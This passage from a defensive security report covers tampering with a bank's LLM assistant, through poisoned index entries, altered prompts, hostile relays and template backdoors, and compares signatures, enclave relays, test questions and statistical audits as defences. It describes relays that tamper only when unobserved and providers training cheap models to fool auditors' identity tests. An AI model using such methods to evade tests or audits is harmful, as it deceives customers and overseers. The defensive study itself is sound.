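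The bank can apply the same idea to any index by overwriting the stored vectors with recomputed ones. This takes little computation for a small collection. Recomputing the vectors for 1,745 passages took 73 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a very small computer.

Wanger proposes a signature called VectorPin, which covers hashes of the text and the vector as well as the name of the embedding model. None of the seven vector stores he surveyed had such a check built in. Because VectorPin covers the text, it would reveal an address that an intruder changed in the index after signing. It would not catch entries forged with a stolen signing key, or a help article that someone altered before the bank embedded and signed it. By default, an intruder can also copy a valid entry over a different record, so the bank should include a record number in what it signs.

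None of these checks verifies that a passage is true. An intruder with access to the bank's publishing system can replace the address in the genuine help article and let the normal process index it. The article's high rank for password questions is still justified, its recomputed vector matches, and its signature is valid.

Automatic checks of meaning may not help either. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a model that detects contradictions to look for updates in which someone had quietly changed a fact. It scored 0.18, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, because it classified a near-copy with one false detail as agreeing with the original. Searching directly for near-copies scored 0.998 but failed on full paraphrases. For a help article, the bank could use a simpler rule that requires a second person to approve any update that adds or changes a web address.

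### Test questions with known answers

The bank can also test the assistant from outside by regularly asking questions whose correct links it already knows. The test should compare only the link addresses, because wording varies even between untampered answers. Running the test through the public page in an ordinary browser would also check for tampering with the page itself.

Suppose tampering affects a share *p* of ordinary questions, and the bank asks *n* test questions chosen in the same way. Each one misses the tampering with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one catches it is:

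1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of detection, the bank needs 29 test questions if *p* is 10%, 299 if it is 1% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. At 100 test questions a day, asking 3,000 would take a month. If customers asked 10,000 questions a day, they would have received about 300 altered answers by then.

Choosing test questions deliberately can work much better than choosing them at random. If an intruder changes every answer about password resets and nothing else, the bank can detect the change with a single question about password resets, however rare such questions are. The bank can test its most sensitive links every hour and use random questions for the rest.

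The formula assumes that the intruder cannot recognise a test. Some of the relays described earlier tampered only under certain conditions, and an intruder could likewise exempt the bank's own accounts. Tests should therefore come from ordinary-looking accounts and connections. Hidden triggers are harder to detect, because any number of ordinary questions would miss a template backdoor like the one Fogel and colleagues built unless one contained the trigger phrase.

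A file hash doesn't have this weakness. If someone adds a backdoor to a model file, the hash changes even if the trigger never fires. The bank must check the whole file, though. Liu and Tsai give the chance of finding a change by checking a random *k* of a file's *N* pieces when *m* of them differ:

1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pieces from *N*. If only one piece differs, the formula reduces to *k*/*N*, so checking half the pieces finds the change half the time.

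Hashes cover only the files the bank checks, and they need a trustworthy reference value. They cannot detect a hostile relay, an altered prompt stored in a database or interference with a running model. Test questions can detect any of these if the tampering changes the answers to those questions, so the two methods complement each other.

### Controlling links in the finished answer

The bank can also inspect links just before the customer sees them. This can stop a bad link no matter which earlier component produced it, but the check must run outside the breached component. If the post-processing code both prepares the answer and checks its links, an intruder who controls that code can skip the check. A separate gateway with its own credentials is safer, although it can't prevent malicious code in the customer's browser from changing the answer later.

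A list of permitted domains suits a bank because its assistant rarely needs to link to other sites. A general search assistant would need a far longer list or would block many useful pages. Reputation checks can cover the open web, but they rely on the same kind of lists as browser warnings and have the same trouble with new addresses.

The most restrictive option is to stop the model from writing addresses. The model would return a label such as "password-reset", and separate code would look up the label in a protected table and insert the matching address. An unknown label would produce no link. An altered prompt or article could still make the assistant choose the wrong page, but only from the bank's own list. The gateway would also need to remove addresses written as plain text, which a customer might copy into a browser. The design would fail if the intruder could edit the table. None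 of the experiments described here tested it.

A link to a permitted domain can still lead to a malicious page. A filter that checks only the domain in the link would approve an open redirect on a permitted site, which is a page that forwards visitors to any address named in the link. Following redirects before approving the link helps, but the attacker's server might send the filter to a harmless page and the customer to a malicious one. An intruder may also have compromised a permitted site, so that the correct address leads to a dangerous page.

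OpenAI gives redirects as one reason for not relying on lists of trusted sites. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that strict lists cause frequent false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings. OpenAI's system checks whether a link's exact address already appears in an independent index of the public web. If it does, the agent can open the page automatically; otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning.

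*Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, an OpenAI safeguard meant to stop an agent from leaking private information inside a web address. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. When Safe Url detects that information from the conversation would go to a third party, it shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

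Safe Url might happen to catch a hijacked link if the phishing page is too new to be in the index, but a phishing page already in the index would pass. OpenAI says the check does not establish that a page's content is trustworthy, and neither account gives a detection rate.

### Recovering after a change

Once the bank discovers a false link, it should first prevent further harm by taking the assistant offline or removing all links from its answers. Staff should then copy the current prompts, files, index and logs before repairing anything, because these may be the only evidence of what the intruder changed. They also need to close the intruder's way in and revoke every credential the intruder could have seen. LiteLLM's October breach, for example, began with an unrevoked key.

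ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard that builds on the British code. According to AI News' *Meeting new ETSI standard AI security*, it requires recovery plans designed for attacks on AI, so that the operator can restore a "known good state".

A clean restore of an LLM application includes the prompts, chat template, model files, index, relay settings, post-processing code and web page. Restoring only the part where staff found the false link could leave a second change in place. The backup must date from before the break-in, which may have happened weeks before anyone noticed. Signed versions and hashes help staff identify a clean copy. Staff should also empty any answer cache, since it could keep supplying the false link after everything else is clean.

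Damage to a few passages may not require a full rollback. If an entry fails its signature check, Wanger recommends removing it from search results, raising an alert and indexing it again from the original document. The bank should check the original first, in case the intruder changed it too.

To find the affected customers, staff can search the logged answers for the false address. They should also search for every answer produced with the altered prompt, file or passage, because the attacker may have used several addresses. This second search is quick if each log entry includes the relevant hashes. If the attacker changed the web page, the server's logs will contain the correct answers, so the bank may have to treat everyone who loaded the page while it was altered as affected.

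The UK code also asks organisations to help users contain and reduce the effects of an incident, according to ISMS.online's *How a New Code of Practice Could Help Mitigate AI Risk*. For the bank, this means telling customers which address was false, when the assistant was showing it and what to do if they entered a password or sent money. The warning should go through the official app, by post or by phone, as customers have no reason to trust the assistant at that point. An email asking them to click a link and change their password would look like another phishing attempt, so any email should tell them to open the app or type the bank's usual address themselves.

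## Proving where an answer came from

A bank can check its own prompts, files and links, but an answer from an outside model provider usually arrives with no proof that it is unchanged. Researchers have proposed attaching such proof to the answer, mostly as a digital signature like those used for prompts and model files. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

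### Shield

Jiang and colleagues designed Shield in 2023 for cases where the user and the model provider are honest but the application between them may not be. The user has one private key, and a service running beside the model has another. For the bank's customer, it would work like this:

1. The customer's software adds a session number, *id*, to the question and signs both: σ₁ = Sign(K_U, (*id*, P_U)).
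2. The bank's application builds its prompt, P_A, and sends it to Shield with the signed question.
3. Shield checks the signature, then asks the model to compare P_U with P_A and look for an attack.
4. If the model finds no attack, it answers P_A. Otherwise, Shield gives it only the customer's question.
5. The application turns the raw answer, R_L, into the finished answer, R_A, and sends R_A back to Shield.
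6. Shield asks the model to compare the two answers. It signs R_A if the model finds no attack and R_L if it finds one.
7. The customer's software checks the signature before accepting the answer.

Each question therefore takes three calls to the model instead of one. The table shows how often Shield detected the attacks in the shopping assistant. Both models date from 2023, so these are historical results.

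| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the question to favour a product | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt altered to favour a product | 92% | 100% |
| Finished answer reworked to favour a product | 71% | 99% |
| Openly toxic text in the database | 100% | 100% |
| Mildly toxic text in the database | 86% | 100% |
| System prompt altered to produce toxic answers | 100% | 100% |

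The signatures prove only that the customer asked this question and that Shield approved this answer. The detection rates measure the model's judgement of everything that happens between those two steps. A model can recognise insults or an unexplained preference for pears from the text alone. But Jiang and colleagues did not test links, and a help article with a false reset address looks like any other help article.

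Shield has a better chance of catching a link that post-processing code has swapped, because the two answers then contain different addresses. Ordinary code could compare those addresses more reliably than a model. The fallback in step 4 could even cause harm at the bank, because without the help article the model might invent a reset address, which Shield would then sign.

The intruder must also be unable to change the customer's software. If that software is only code on the bank's web page, an intruder who can edit the page can remove the check. An app already installed on the customer's phone would be safer.

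### Signing the commands in a response

Luo and colleagues designed sign-c to stop relays from altering the commands that agents run. The model provider signs each response, and a small program beside the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. The signature covers:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session and *t* the turn. Including both prevents a relay from reusing an old signed command. *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the response that triggers actions, and H is again a hash function. The function κ puts its input into a standard form. For a response, it keeps only each command's name and arguments, in order, and the reason the model stopped.

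Luo and colleagues sign so little because honest relays often reformat responses. Reordering the fields or changing the spacing would invalidate a signature over the raw text. The standard form stays the same after such changes but not after a change to a command. When the researchers also signed the prose, the check rejected every reformatted response.

A relay might instead delete the signature and pass the response off as unsigned. To prevent this, the checking program treats a missing signature as tampering. It has the provider's public key and a record that the provider signs its responses, both built in at installation or downloaded beforehand directly from the provider's website. The relay can still refuse to forward a response, but the user will notice.

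In tests, sign-c rejected every tampered response, including 353 altered programming exercises and 58 altered fixes to Django, and none of 694 untampered ones. It added a median delay of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the model's response time. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not relays that reassemble streamed responses or translate between providers' formats, so untampered responses passing through those relays might fail the check.

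### Links in ordinary prose

sign-c would not protect a link in the text of an answer. A relay could replace the bank's reset address there, and the signature would remain valid. An address inside a command, such as an instruction to download a file, is covered.

The standard form could be extended to include every web address in the answer, in order. Changes to spacing would not affect that list, but a swapped link would. Luo and colleagues mention a similar extension for agents that run code embedded in prose, but they did not test one for links. Adding web addresses would still not protect phone numbers or account numbers from tampering.

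The signature in *AEX* covers the whole response, including prose. *AEX* puts the response in a standard form, so the order of the fields doesn't affect the signature, but changing a single letter of the answer invalidates it. For streamed answers, it uses a hash chain, which reveals missing, added or reordered pieces.

*AEX* still allows relays to rewrite answers legitimately if the recipient trusts them. These relays sign a receipt that links the original answer to the new one. The receipt identifies who made the change but does not show that the change was proper. If the bank's post-processing code could sign receipts, an intruder who controlled it could replace a link and sign a receipt for the change.

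The bank's customer would not normally see any of these signatures. The provider signs R_L, and the bank's server checks the signature before post-processing. Adding even a disclaimer makes R_A different from the signed text, so the customer's browser would need a receipt or a new signature from the bank to verify R_A.

### Relays sealed in secure hardware

A relay can also be built so that its operator cannot read or change the traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, from June 2026, puts the part of the relay that handles messages in an enclave, an area that the hardware isolates even from the computer's owner. The hardware hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.

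The user's software sends the question only if that hash matches the hash of reviewed source code. The program in the enclave then passes the question and answer along unchanged, and only to addresses fixed in the reviewed code. Login, billing and account selection stay outside the enclave, where the operator can still manage them.

This protects both commands and links in prose, and the model provider does not have to do anything new. It also works against relays that start tampering only after 50 requests, because the operator cannot alter any response. A user's check would fail if the operator loaded a different program.

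Users still have to trust several things:

- the enclave hardware and its manufacturer;
- the checking software on their own machine;
- the relay's 851 lines of code, and whoever reviewed them;
- the organisations that issue web certificates;
- the model provider.

An attestation identifies the running program but does not show that it is safe, so reviewing its code matters. In a small test, the researchers planted ten faults in the relay's code. The coding agent Codex found eight, and Claude Code found all ten.

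For a small request, the sealed relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, 2.0 milliseconds more than the same relay without an enclave. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay rose to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which may be enough to reconstruct part of a streamed answer.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) adds a signed record of where each request went. The client specifies which providers and models the gateway may use, when it may switch between them and what prices apply. A program in an enclave follows these rules, then signs a record of the route, the reported usage, the charge and a hash of the complete response.

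For example, a bank might allow provider B only if provider A times out. A record showing that the gateway called B without trying A first would fail the bank's check, even though B is on the list. The record would not prove which model B ran, because the gateway has only the model name it requested.

Protection added 0.442 milliseconds of latency compared with an ordinary gateway, at the 95th percentile with one request at a time. Wang and Tian measured this without enclave hardware, so it is not comparable with the sealed relay's 5.7 milliseconds. They also completed 30 live requests through an enclave on Amazon's cloud, but each request had only one permitted route. They tested switching between providers with simulated services.

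### Statistical tests of which model is answering

A customer who gets no signatures or attestations can still compare a service's answers with those of the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of doing this.

The simplest way to check which model produced an answer is to ask it. This fails if the operator adds a system prompt telling the model to give another name, and even a correct answer usually gives only the model's family and developer, not its size. Another method is to train a classifier to recognise a model's writing style. In earlier work, such classifiers distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, but Cai and colleagues found that the method did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model.

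Model equality testing compares two sets of answers, one from the service and one from the genuine model. It measures how different they are, then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets to see how large a difference would arise by chance. A service can weaken this test by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. If *p* is the share of answers from the genuine model, the service's answers follow the distribution:

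P_mixed = p · P_genuine + (1 − p) · P_substitute

The difference from the genuine model is therefore:

P_mixed − P_genuine = (1 − p) · (P_substitute − P_genuine)

If the service substitutes 10% of its answers, the difference shrinks to a tenth of the original. Detecting it then takes roughly a hundred times as many answers, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

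Cai and colleagues got stronger evidence from log probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each token. In March 2025, seven of the eleven services they surveyed provided at least some. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test that also estimates the share of substituted answers. Its main benchmark covers 16 models from ten families.

A test result can also go out of date. In the second round of tests by Wu and colleagues, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a warning.

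A dishonest provider can also train a cheap model to pass an auditor's test. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, fine-tuned small models on a larger model's answers to the kinds of questions auditors ask. They then had each small model write several answers to each question, used their own copy of the auditor's test to pick the most convincing answer, and trained the model on the chosen answers too. They assumed the provider knew the auditor's method but not the exact questions.

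The table shows how often the small models passed as larger models from the same family, before and after this training. LLMmap sends a model questions designed to reveal its identity, and LLM-idiosyncrasies examines the model's writing style.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12% | 76–95% |
| LLM-idiosyncrasies | 7–29% | 59–71% |
| Model equality testing | 7–43% | 23–60% |

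Model equality testing was the hardest to fool, and the attack did not cause all of its failures, since one untrained small model already passed 43% of the time. When imitating a model from a different family, the small models passed the writing-style test more than 95% of the time but almost never passed LLMmap.

The training copied the larger models' style but not their ability. One small model passed LLMmap 95% of the time but solved only 9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 50% for the model it imitated. Tests with difficult questions, like those Wu and colleagues used, might still expose it. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

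These audits are a poor way to find hijacked links, because an attacker can leave the genuine model in place and change only its answers about password resets.

Cryptographic proofs could replace statistical methods. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a proof that a named model produced a particular response, which anyone could check on an ordinary processor without seeing the model's weights. Such methods are still developing, and *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a limitation of earlier proofs, involving weights that take almost no computation to run.

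### A valid signature on a false link

None of these methods would help if an intruder had changed the reset address in the bank's help article before the customer asked the question. Suppose the bank's provider signs whole responses and the bank uses a sealed relay:

1. The retriever fetches the altered article, so the prompt P_A contains the false address.
2. The genuine model copies the address into its raw answer, R_L.
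3. The provider signs R_L, giving the signature σ.
4. The sealed relay delivers R_L and σ unchanged.
5. The bank's server checks the signature and gets Verify(PK, R_L, σ) = true.
6. The page displays the false address as a button.

Every check gives the correct result, because nobody changed the answer after the model wrote it. A proof that the right model ran would also be valid. An altered system prompt would have the same effect. A "verified" badge on the page might even make the false link more convincing to customers.

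The signature would still help investigators. Both sign-c and *AEX* tie the response to the request, so the bank could match the signed response to its stored copy of P_A. If the false address was already in that prompt, the relay between the bank and the provider did not insert it. Investigators could then focus on the index and the system prompt.

In the table, changes before generation affect the question, prompt or index. Changes during generation affect the model or the software that runs it, and changes after generation affect the finished answer.

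| Defence | Before generation | During generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed prompts and model files | Altered prompts | Altered model files, if checked when loaded | No |
| Shield | An altered question; other changes only if the model notices them | No | Changes in post-processing if the model notices them; any change after signing |
| sign-c | A request altered by a relay | No | Altered commands, but not prose |
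| *AEX* | A request altered by a relay | No | Any change, unless a trusted party signed for it |
| Sealed relay | Prevents changes at the relay | No | Prevents changes at the relay |
| Gateway provenance record | Prevents changes at the gateway and exposes a forbidden route | No | Prevents changes at the gateway |
| Statistical audit | Only if the change affects the test answers | Some substituted models | Only if the change affects the test answers |
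| Attested model server | No, unless the attestation also covers the prompt and index | Software that differs from the approved version | Prevents changes until the answer leaves the protected server |

### What providers offer now

Customers of the largest American providers cannot yet get this kind of proof through the ordinary interfaces. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a survey of ways to oversee AI systems in use, found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any service that runs models in attested hardware. Google and Amazon sell such hardware through their clouds, but their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, do not offer attestation to customers who send questions. According to the survey, offering it would be feasible within two to three years if regulators required it.

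Some other companies already offer attestation. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) lists Alibaba Cloud, which publishes software for customers of its protected model service, and Apple, whose Private Cloud Compute runs on attested Apple hardware. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* lists attested gateways from OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala. Customers of these gateways can check the attestation only after sending a question, and the gateways may transform the traffic. OpenGradient's gateway also signs hashes of responses.

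Signing by model providers is less advanced. Luo and colleagues write that providers attach no verifiable signature to their responses. They propose that providers sign each response and publish the public key on their own websites. They tested sign-c by attaching their own signing software to a widely used open-source relay.

A simpler way for a bank to protect its answers from relays is to connect directly to the model provider. Ordinary encryption then prevents anyone in between from changing the answer, but the bank can no longer reach several providers through one service.
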